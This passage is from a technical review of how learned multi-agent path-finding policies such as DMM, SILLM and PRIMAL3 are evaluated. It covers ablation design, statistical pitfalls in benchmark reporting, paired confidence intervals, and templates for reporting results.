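The first column also helps explain the zeros in the warehouse. Like agents with a single round, agents that read only their own messages learn nothing from their neighbours' messages, but they still complete all four rounds. With 32 agents, they solve 28% of the mazes, while the one-round version solves none of the warehouse instances. Mazes are usually the harder maps, as they were for MAPF-GPT, so the missing rounds probably reduce success in the warehouse more than the missing information does.

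### Dependence and benefit

All three tests have the same flaw. They remove or corrupt an input, which puts the network in conditions that never occurred in training. For example, an agent that could see a neighbour during training normally also received that neighbour's message. An agent that sees the neighbour but gets no message may choose badly even if the message would have contained nothing useful.

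Two differences need to be kept apart:

Dependence = S(full) − S(input removed from the finished network)

Benefit = S(full) − S(network retrained without the input)

Suppose a network solves 94% of instances normally, none with its messages removed, and 90% after retraining without messages. Removing messages from the finished network lowers its success rate by 94 percentage points, but training with them adds only 4, because the retrained network has learned to solve most instances from its own observations. The result is easier to interpret if removing the messages from the finished network changes nothing, since that network then does not need them.

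For LC-MAPF, the control would be a second network trained for all four rounds with each agent reading only its own messages. It would have the same size and amount of computation, so any difference in performance would measure how much the neighbours' messages help. MAPF-GPT is only a rough substitute for this control, because its architecture, size and training data differ. LC-MAPF and the control need the same training effort and several seeds each, since the benefit may be just a few points.

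*MAPF-GPT* includes one comparison relevant to neighbours, in which the model was retrained without any agent's goal position. Its success rate fell by 1.3 points both in the warehouse and on the small puzzle maps, 1.9 on random maps and 3.0 on mazes, but rose on city maps. Knowing exactly where neighbours are going therefore seems to bring little benefit, though the model could still see each neighbour's greedy action. *MAPF-GPT* does not include a version retrained with the neighbours hidden altogether, which a test of coordination would need most.

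Changing the architecture can also affect a comparison between networks with and without messages. Yang and colleagues replaced MAPF-World's transformer with MAGAT+, a message-passing network, and kept the training objective. The transformer generally did better, so passing messages doesn't guarantee a better policy.

### SILLM trained with and without communication

Jiang and colleagues trained three versions of SILLM's network separately by imitation and compared them on the large maps. One version used their own spatial communication, one used attention-based communication and one had no communication.

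In the spatial version, each agent turns its surroundings, including its cost-to-go, into a list of 32 numbers and sends it to the agents within view. The receiver places each list on a grid at the sender's relative position and fills the other cells with −1. It combines this grid with its own map of obstacles, agents and its goal, and another network produces the action probabilities. In the attention-based version, the network merges the neighbours' messages and represents positions only implicitly.

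Spatial communication consistently outperformed both alternatives. Because the version without communication was trained separately, the gap measures how much communication helps, not just how much a trained policy depends on it. SILLM's input shows where the neighbours are but not where they are going, so agents get that information mainly through messages. The advantage over the attention-based version suggests that performance also depends on whether the network can identify the exact position each message comes from.

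SILLM collects its training data in 12 rounds. In each round, the current network proposes paths for the next 15 steps, and a search planner improves them. A better network provides better starting paths, which may lead to better labels. If each version collected its own data this way, part of the advantage could come from the labels. Training all three versions on one fixed dataset would remove this difference in labels.

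The comparison shows that communication improves throughput, but finding out how the agents use that communication would still require a single-state test. They might make way for each other or just avoid crowded areas.

### A precedent from StarCraft

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) was already a popular benchmark when *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) showed that it required little information about other agents, or about anything else. SMAC has 14 battle scenarios from the computer game StarCraft II, in which each learned agent controls one unit. *SMACv2* compared policies trained on only the time step and the agent's identity with policies that had the usual observations.

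The restricted policies did worse overall. But with one of the two training methods, they matched the full policies on at least four scenarios, and they failed under both methods on only four. The units and their starting positions were the same in every battle, so a memorised list of actions could win.

These policies were trained without observations, so their success directly shows that observations aren't needed to win such scenarios. However, the policies also received a list of the actions available at each step, which reveals whether an enemy is in range. Path-finding tests can leak information in the same way. If the simulator removes moves into occupied cells from an agent's options, a policy that isn't given its neighbours' positions still gets information about where some of them are.

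The same paper introduced a replacement benchmark, SMACv2, which randomises teams and starting positions. Policies given only the time step failed on all of its maps. Path-finding benchmarks already use many different starts and goals, so memorised actions are less of a problem there, and the greedy rule is the more likely shortcut.

### What later work adds

Random starting positions do not ensure that agents respond to each other. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) shows how agents that train together can settle on a fixed convention. In the paper's game, four agents choose actions and earn a shared reward for predicting each other's choices. Simple networks without memory scored 9.59 when they could see their neighbours' previous actions and 9.23 when they could see nothing. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with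 partners that followed fixed cycles, the scores fell to 4.04 and 4.62, respectively. The agents that could see had not learned to adapt to their partners. Networks with memory did learn to adapt when they trained with such partners from the start.

In path-finding, the tester could replace half of the learned agents with agents that follow the greedy rule, under the same shield. If greedy agents are worse partners, the total score would probably fall whether or not the learned agents respond to them, so the tester should look at the remaining learned agents' decisions. If they keep entering a corridor because "the agent travelling right goes first", even when the greedy agent opposite doesn't yield, they are following a convention rather than responding to the other agent.

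Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, later examined 37 scenarios from several benchmarks. Memory significantly improved performance in only 16 of them, or 43%. To detect the use of teammates' information, the study measures how much one agent's history and observation help to predict another agent's action, beyond what the second agent's own history and observation already reveal:

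I(historyᵢ, observationᵢ ; actionⱼ | historyⱼ, observationⱼ)

This conditional mutual information is zero if agent i's information adds nothing. Estimates from limited data can be above zero by chance, so the study repeats the calculation with shuffled actions and counts a result only if it exceeds the shuffled baseline.

By this measure, teammates' information helped predict actions in 26 of the 37 scenarios. In the cooking game Overcooked, the share rose from one of five layouts to nine of eleven after a redesign that deliberately hid information from teammates, which suggests the measure works. In a faster reimplementation of the StarCraft battles, however, the share was the same for the old maps (six of nine) and the SMACv2-style maps (two of three). The StarCraft redesign may not have increased the need for teammates' information, although three new maps are too few to be sure.

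A tester can calculate the measure from ordinary logs, but it detects statistical dependence, not causation. As with the agreement rate, the tester should use the policy's proposed actions, because PIBT links the agents' executed moves. Even then, two agents' choices can be related because both respond to something missing from the second agent's record. Moving the neighbour and running the network again avoids this problem and takes very little effort in a simulator.

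## Reading and reporting benchmark results

Most of the tests so far require the trained network or its logs, but a reader of a paper usually has only the published scores and must judge from them how much learning contributed. Two results for DMM show how much a reader can infer from such scores.

### Up to a million agents in mazes

Vyaltsev and colleagues ran a small version of DMM (about 0.8 million parameters) with CS-PIBT in mazes of 2,304 by 2,304 cells. They ran plain PIBT on the same mazes, starts and goals, with the same limit of 32,768 steps. They tested each number of agents in four scenarios, each in a different maze.

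| Agents | Runs finished by DMM | Runs finished by PIBT | Agents on goal when PIBT stopped | Agents off goal (average) | Time per step, DMM | Time per step, PIBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 98.91% | 1,400 | 440 ms | 11 ms |
| 262,144 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 97.83% | 5,700 | 489 ms | 15 ms |
| 524,288 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 95.46% | 23,800 | 529 ms | 33 ms |
| 1,048,576 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 89.15% | 113,800 | 763 ms | 229 ms |

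This is close to a matched greedy baseline. Learning adds 100 percentage points to the success rate at every population size. It raises the share of agents on their goals by 1.1 points with 131,072 agents and by 10.9 points with a million.

An agent alone on the map always reaches its goal under the greedy rule, so PIBT falls short only because agents get in each other's way. The share of agents off goal roughly doubles each time the population doubles, which fits this explanation. The network's ranking therefore helps with interference between agents in all 16 scenarios.

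The result doesn't show where DMM's advantage comes from. Part of it could come from DMM's random provisional choices, and a run with the noisy greedy rule would test this. The experiment also uses only mazes at this scale, which favours DMM. Mazes supplied 60% of its imitation data, and they usually contain dead ends, a known weakness of PIBT.

### What an all-or-nothing score exaggerates

If each of N agents independently fails to reach its goal with probability ε, then

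success rate = (1 − ε)^N ≈ e^(−Nε)

With 131,072 agents, a method can finish half its runs only if fewer than about one agent in 190,000 fails. A method that left ten agents off goal on average would finish about one run in 22,000. Over four runs, it would almost certainly score zero, the same score as PIBT, which left 113,800 agents off goal.

*PRIMAL3* uses this relationship to compare its own system with HMAGAT. As teams grew from 1,000 to 10,000 agents at constant density, HMAGAT's success rate fell from 83.5% to 25.0%, while PRIMAL3's stayed between 95% and 99%. A constant failure rate of about one agent in 6,800 would produce nearly the same decline for HMAGAT, so its decisions need not have become worse in larger teams. PRIMAL3 was still more reliable, with a failure rate per agent about 16 times lower on average. The formula is only a rough guide, because one blocked agent often blocks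 others.

The share of agents on goal can also make a failure look smaller than it is. With 131,072 agents, PIBT didn't finish even though it had about seven times as many steps as DMM needed on average. Plotting the share against time would show whether PIBT was stuck or still making progress, which the final share doesn't show.

Neither figure is a good guide to how a lifelong system performs. Throughput would have to be measured separately, and PIBT's much faster steps could then be an advantage.

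### The 1,598 MovingAI tasks

DMM's score of 1,598 out of 1,600 comes from 32 maps with 50 tasks each. Every task uses the largest number of agents available for it, from 32 to 8,000. The version with three million parameters achieved this score using CS-PIBT and a rule called Repeat-State Escape.

The rule stores every arrangement the group has been in. If CS-PIBT proposes one of these again, the rule finds the highest-priority agent that is not yet finished and has another option, and forbids its proposed move. CS-PIBT then replans the step. The rule keeps adding bans in this way until CS-PIBT proposes a new arrangement, and all the bans lapse once the agents move.

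The rule compares whole arrangements, so it detects a loop only when every agent is back where it was at the same earlier step. While a third agent crosses the map, two others can step back and forth for a long time without triggering the rule.

Neither the main comparison nor the appendix on the benchmark protocol includes a greedy policy with CS-PIBT and this rule. The appendix on the rule tests nine configurations, all with learned policies. The table lists how many tasks each configuration solved, with the average sum of costs in brackets. These averages cover only the 1,526 tasks that all nine configurations solved.

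| Policy | Sampling, no rule | Sampling, with rule | Most probable choice, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAGAT | 1,556 (362,741) | 1,576 (361,858) | 1,543 (334,302) |
| DMM, 0.8 million parameters | 1,593 (369,955) | 1,592 (369,956) | 1,593 (321,085) |
| DMM, 3 million parameters | 1,599 (335,999) | 1,599 (336,001) | 1,598 (311,768) |

(For DMM, "sampling" refers to the provisional choices in its communication rounds.)

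With sampling, the large DMM solves 1,599 tasks whether or not the rule is active, so the rule doesn't explain its success. The rule adds 20 tasks to HMAGAT's total. When both policies use sampling, CS-PIBT and the rule, DMM solves 23 more tasks than HMAGAT. That difference can be credited to DMM's network and training.

Without running PIBT as a baseline under the same limit, we can't tell how many of the 1,599 tasks depend on learning. If PIBT solved 1,300 of them, the learned contribution would be 299 tasks, and if it solved 1,590, the contribution would be 9. PIBT often fails on crowded one-shot instances, so the contribution may well be large.

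### Instances that cannot separate the methods

Including instances that every method solves in an average makes the methods look more alike. Suzuki and Okumura trained policies that blend the outputs of four networks, each specialised in one type of map. They built one mixture from MAGAT networks and another from ReCAT, their own compact design. Both solved every instance on small empty maps and at least 99% in a sorting centre. The ReCAT mixture leads by 7.8 percentage points across all seven map types, and by 10.7 when those two easy types are excluded.

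Instances that no method solves lower every method's success rate by the same proportion. Vyaltsev and colleagues left a 33rd MovingAI map, a maze, out of their comparison because no method had solved any of its largest tasks in preliminary runs. Counting those 50 tasks as failures would lower DMM's success rate from 99.9% to 96.8% without changing the ranking of the methods. A paper should state such exclusions, as theirs does, and report results separately for each map and number of agents.

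### Costs that leave out failures

Averaging costs over only the instances each method solved can make a method look better because it failed on the hard ones. In an invented example, method A solves 80 easy instances at a cost of 100 each and 20 hard ones at 200 each, so its average is 120. Method B solves only the easy ones, at 110 each. B's average is lower, although A is better on every instance.

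Comparing costs only on the instances both methods solved fixes this, and A then leads by 100 to 110. But the shared set leaves out the hard instances, where coordination probably matters most, so the number of failures has to be reported beside the cost.

Counting the full step limit for each agent that fails to arrive doesn't solve the problem either. Tang and colleagues compared RAILGUN with DCC, a learned policy whose agents choose which neighbours to communicate with. In a warehouse with 64 agents, RAILGUN solved 97% of the instances and DCC 86%, yet DCC had the lower average sum of costs, 2,620 against 2,920. These averages appear to include failed runs. An agent that never arrives adds at most 128 steps to a total of thousands, so runs in which only a few agents fail to arrive raise DCC's average very little.

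A score's name can mislead too. The POGEMA benchmark, which Tang and colleagues used, has a score called "Coordination":

1 − collisions / (agents × steps)

The measure is useful for collision avoidance, but a high value is not evidence of coordination in the sense used here, because a group that never moves gets a perfect score.

### Step limits against time limits

In the MovingAI comparison, the learned policies were limited to 5,000 steps and the search-based planners to 600 seconds. *PRIMAL3* limits learned policies to 512 steps and search planners to 30 seconds. Under such rules, a search planner can fail because it computes too slowly, but a learned policy cannot.

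The choice of step or time limit can decide the result. In the large mazes, both methods had the same step limit, and DMM finished 16 runs while the other method finished none. DMM's fastest run took roughly 34 minutes, so neither method would have finished a run under a 30-minute limit. With a million agents, DMM also came close to the step limit, as its slowest run took 29,508 of the 32,768 steps. Reporting the share of runs finished by each step and by each minute would let readers apply their own limit.

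### Competitors outside their training maps

Suzuki and Okumura fine-tuned their policies on four of the six map types in their overall score. They ran HMAGAT and MAPF-GPT-DDG from their official releases, without the same fine-tuning. With CS-PIBT, these are the average success rates:

| Policy | Fine-tuned on the four map types | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ReCAT, 782,000 parameters | yes | 94.9% |
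| ReCAT, 121,000 parameters | no | 81.4% |
| MAPF-GPT-DDG | no | 80.2% |
| HMAGAT | no | 80.1% |

The large ReCAT leads HMAGAT by 14.8 points, but the small one, without fine-tuning, leads by only 1.3. Some of the 14.8-point lead may come from the larger network. Fine-tuning HMAGAT on the same maps would show how much of it comes from the training data.

An extreme case is RAILGUN, which was trained on 32 by 32 mazes with at most 128 agents. Choe tested the released model on large layouts with 10,000 agents, where it completed almost no tasks. Choe reported this result in an appendix and left RAILGUN out of the main comparison, where beating it would have shown little about the quality of Choe's policy.

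### Choosing the best configuration afterwards

On the nine MovingAI configurations, the choice of settings about doubles the gap in solution cost between the large DMM and HMAGAT. On the shared tasks, DMM's solution cost is 7% lower whether both policies sample or both take their most probable choices. The main comparison uses DMM's lower-cost setting (most probable choices) and HMAGAT's higher-cost one (sampling), which widens the gap to 14%. HMAGAT solves 33 more tasks when it samples, which is a reason for this pairing, but a reader who sees only the main comparison might credit the whole 14% to the network.

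In *PRIMAL3*, the full system's success rate of 93.5% on mazes with 64 agents is also the best result from a search over 121 combinations of two settings. One setting controls how far ahead agents consider possible conflicts. In the 110 combinations where it is above zero, most success rates are between about 87% and 91%.

Luck could explain the best score. If all 110 combinations had a true success rate of 89% and each ran on its own 200 instances, the highest score would still be around 94 or 95%. Using the same instances for every combination would reduce this effect. The safest remedy is to choose the settings on one set of instances and report the score on another.

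### Too few training seeds

Running one trained network on thousands of instances gives a precise score for that network, but doesn't show how much retraining would change the score. Choe trained three networks that differed only in their random seed. On a random map with 20,000 agents, they reached throughputs of 54.9, 40.0 and 67.5, while SILLM reached 47.8 with traffic-aware guidance. With a single seed, Choe's method could have scored anywhere from 16% below SILLM to 41% above it.

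The average is 54.1, but because the three values differ so much, the 95% confidence interval runs from 20 to 88. With 10,000 agents on the same map, the results from the three seeds differed by at most 0.1. Whether three seeds are enough therefore depends on the setting, so a paper should list the result for each seed.

### A paired comparison

When both methods run on the same instances, the comparison should use the pairs. In this invented example, a learned policy and its matched greedy baseline each attempt 200 instances:

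| | Greedy rule solves it | Greedy rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy solves it | 150 | 24 |
| Learned policy fails | 10 | 16 |

The learned policy solves 174 instances (87%) and the greedy rule 160 (80%). Only the 34 instances on which they differ separate them. With b for the instances that only the learned policy solves, c for those that only the greedy rule solves, and n for the total:

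difference = (b − c)/n = (24 − 10)/200 = 7 percentage points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(34 − 0.98)/200 ≈ 2.9 points

The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 1.4 to 12.6 points. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would give −0.2 to 14.2, which includes zero. Pairing the runs narrows the interval because both methods tend to succeed on the same easy instances and fail on the same hard ones.

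Published totals sometimes allow this calculation. With sampling and the repeated-state rule, the large DMM failed on one MovingAI task and HMAGAT failed on 24. DMM therefore solved 23 or 24 tasks that HMAGAT did not, and HMAGAT solved at most one that DMM did not. Their success rates differ by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval of about 0.8 to 2.0.

That interval treats the 1,600 tasks as independent, but they come from only 32 maps. If most of HMAGAT's failures are on one map, the result mainly describes that map. A better method is to draw 32 maps at random with replacement, using all 50 tasks from each, and recalculate the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

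The formula also becomes unreliable when one method wins every time. In each of the 16 large-maze scenarios, DMM was the only method that finished, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. An exact binomial interval for the share of such scenarios that only DMM would finish runs from 79% to 100%. If the same four mazes were used for every number of agents and only the mazes count as independent, the interval starts at 40%.

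For costs and throughput, the tester takes the difference on each instance, averages these differences and calculates the interval from their spread. If an instance has several runs, their average counts as one value.

### What six recent papers report

The table covers six papers from 2025 and 2026. Here, a "smart shield", such as CS-PIBT, looks for alternative moves instead of just making agents wait.

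| Paper | Greedy policy with the same shield | Results without a smart shield | Information about failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vyaltsev and colleagues (DMM) | Only in the large mazes | On POGEMA, but not on MovingAI or in the large mazes | Share of agents on goal in the large mazes; collisions in some tests |
| The LC-MAPF paper | No; all shielded policies are learned | Yes, as the main results | Collisions in some tests |
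| *PRIMAL3* | No | No | Share of agents that arrive; estimated failure rate per agent |
| Suzuki and Okumura (ReCAT) | No | Yes, for all ten policies in the overall comparison | Success rate by map type |
| Choe | No; PIBT runs with its own way of resolving collisions | Yes; the policy uses only the simulator's cancellations | Tasks and longest stop per agent; delays by place |
| Tang and colleagues (RAILGUN) | No | Yes; the policy uses no smart shield | Success by number of agents; deadlock suggested as a cause |

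Only the DMM paper runs the greedy rule with the same shield as its policy, and only in one experiment, though the SSIL and SILLM studies both included PIBT.

Suzuki and Okumura tested ten learned policies on the same 2,800 instances under both CS-PIBT and a naive shield, which is close to a full crossed ablation. HMAGAT and MAPF-GPT-DDG score almost the same under CS-PIBT, at 80.1% and 80.2%, but 37.4% and 55.0% under the naive shield. Adding the greedy rule under both shields would show how much learning contributes to each of the ten policies.

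Choe gives the most detailed account of where a policy performs poorly. In Berlin, 0.63% of the agents completed no task in 2,500 steps, and most of these kept moving without reaching a goal. A map shows that delays cluster in certain areas, including some that Choe interprets as large cul-de-sacs. Such detail is much more useful than average throughput to someone trying to improve the policy.

A one-shot study can sort its failures by looking at, say, the last 100 steps before the limit:

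- In a deadlock, no agent that is off its goal moves.
- In a livelock, agents move, but their total cost-to-go doesn't fall.
- In a slow run, the total cost-to-go is still falling.

A longer limit would probably help only the slow runs. The tester can then check whether the stuck agents are blocked by an agent resting on its goal or by traffic in a bottleneck.

### A minimum report

A paper can describe its test conditions in a short table:

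| Condition | What to state |
|---|---|
| System | Shield, guidance, priorities, tie-breaking, rules against repeated states, and how the policy orders its actions |
| Maps | Types and sizes, and which types each method trained on |
| Instances | Number per map and number of agents, and any exclusions with reasons |
| Limits | Steps and time for every method, and the hardware |
| Settings | How many configurations the team tried, and on which instances it chose among them |
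| Repetition | Number of training seeds, and number of runs per instance |

The results then go into a second table, with one copy for each combination of map type and number of agents. For lifelong path-finding, throughput replaces the success rate, and the table omits the rows on arrivals and one-shot costs.

| Result | Greedy rule | Noisy greedy rule | Learned policy | Learned minus greedy, with 95% interval |
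|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, naive shield | | | | |
| Success rate, full system | | | | |
| Share of agents on goal at the limit | | | | |
| Sum of costs on instances both solve | | | | |
| Time per step | | | | |
| Override rate | | | | |
| Failures: deadlock / livelock / slow | | | | |

The wording of the conclusion should match the pattern of results:

| Pattern of results | Wording it permits |
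|---|---|
| The policy beats other learned policies, but there is no greedy run with the same shield (DMM on MovingAI) | "This was the best of the learned policies tested with this shield." |
| The interval for the learned contribution is wide and includes zero | "The test was too small to show whether learning helps." |
| The interval is narrow and close to zero | "With this shield, learning makes little or no difference to the score." |
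| The policy beats the greedy rule with the naive shield but not with CS-PIBT | "The network has learned to avoid collisions, but CS-PIBT makes this skill largely unnecessary." |
| The policy beats the greedy rule, but there is no noisy greedy run (DMM in the large mazes) | "The learned system solves instances that plain PIBT does not solve within this limit." |
| The policy beats the greedy rule but not the noisy greedy rule | "Random variation in the moves may explain the gain." |
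| The policy beats both rules, but no one has tested its use of information about other agents | "Learning improves the ranking of actions on these maps." |
| The policy beats both rules, and a copy retrained without information about other agents does equally well | "Learning improves the ranking, but the gain does not depend on information about other agents." |
| The policy beats both rules, its choices change when its neighbours change, and a copy retrained without information about them loses the gain | "The policy coordinates on these maps with this shield." |
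| The policy coordinates by these tests, but a stronger hand-written rule scores as well | "The policy coordinates, but a simple rule can replace it here." |
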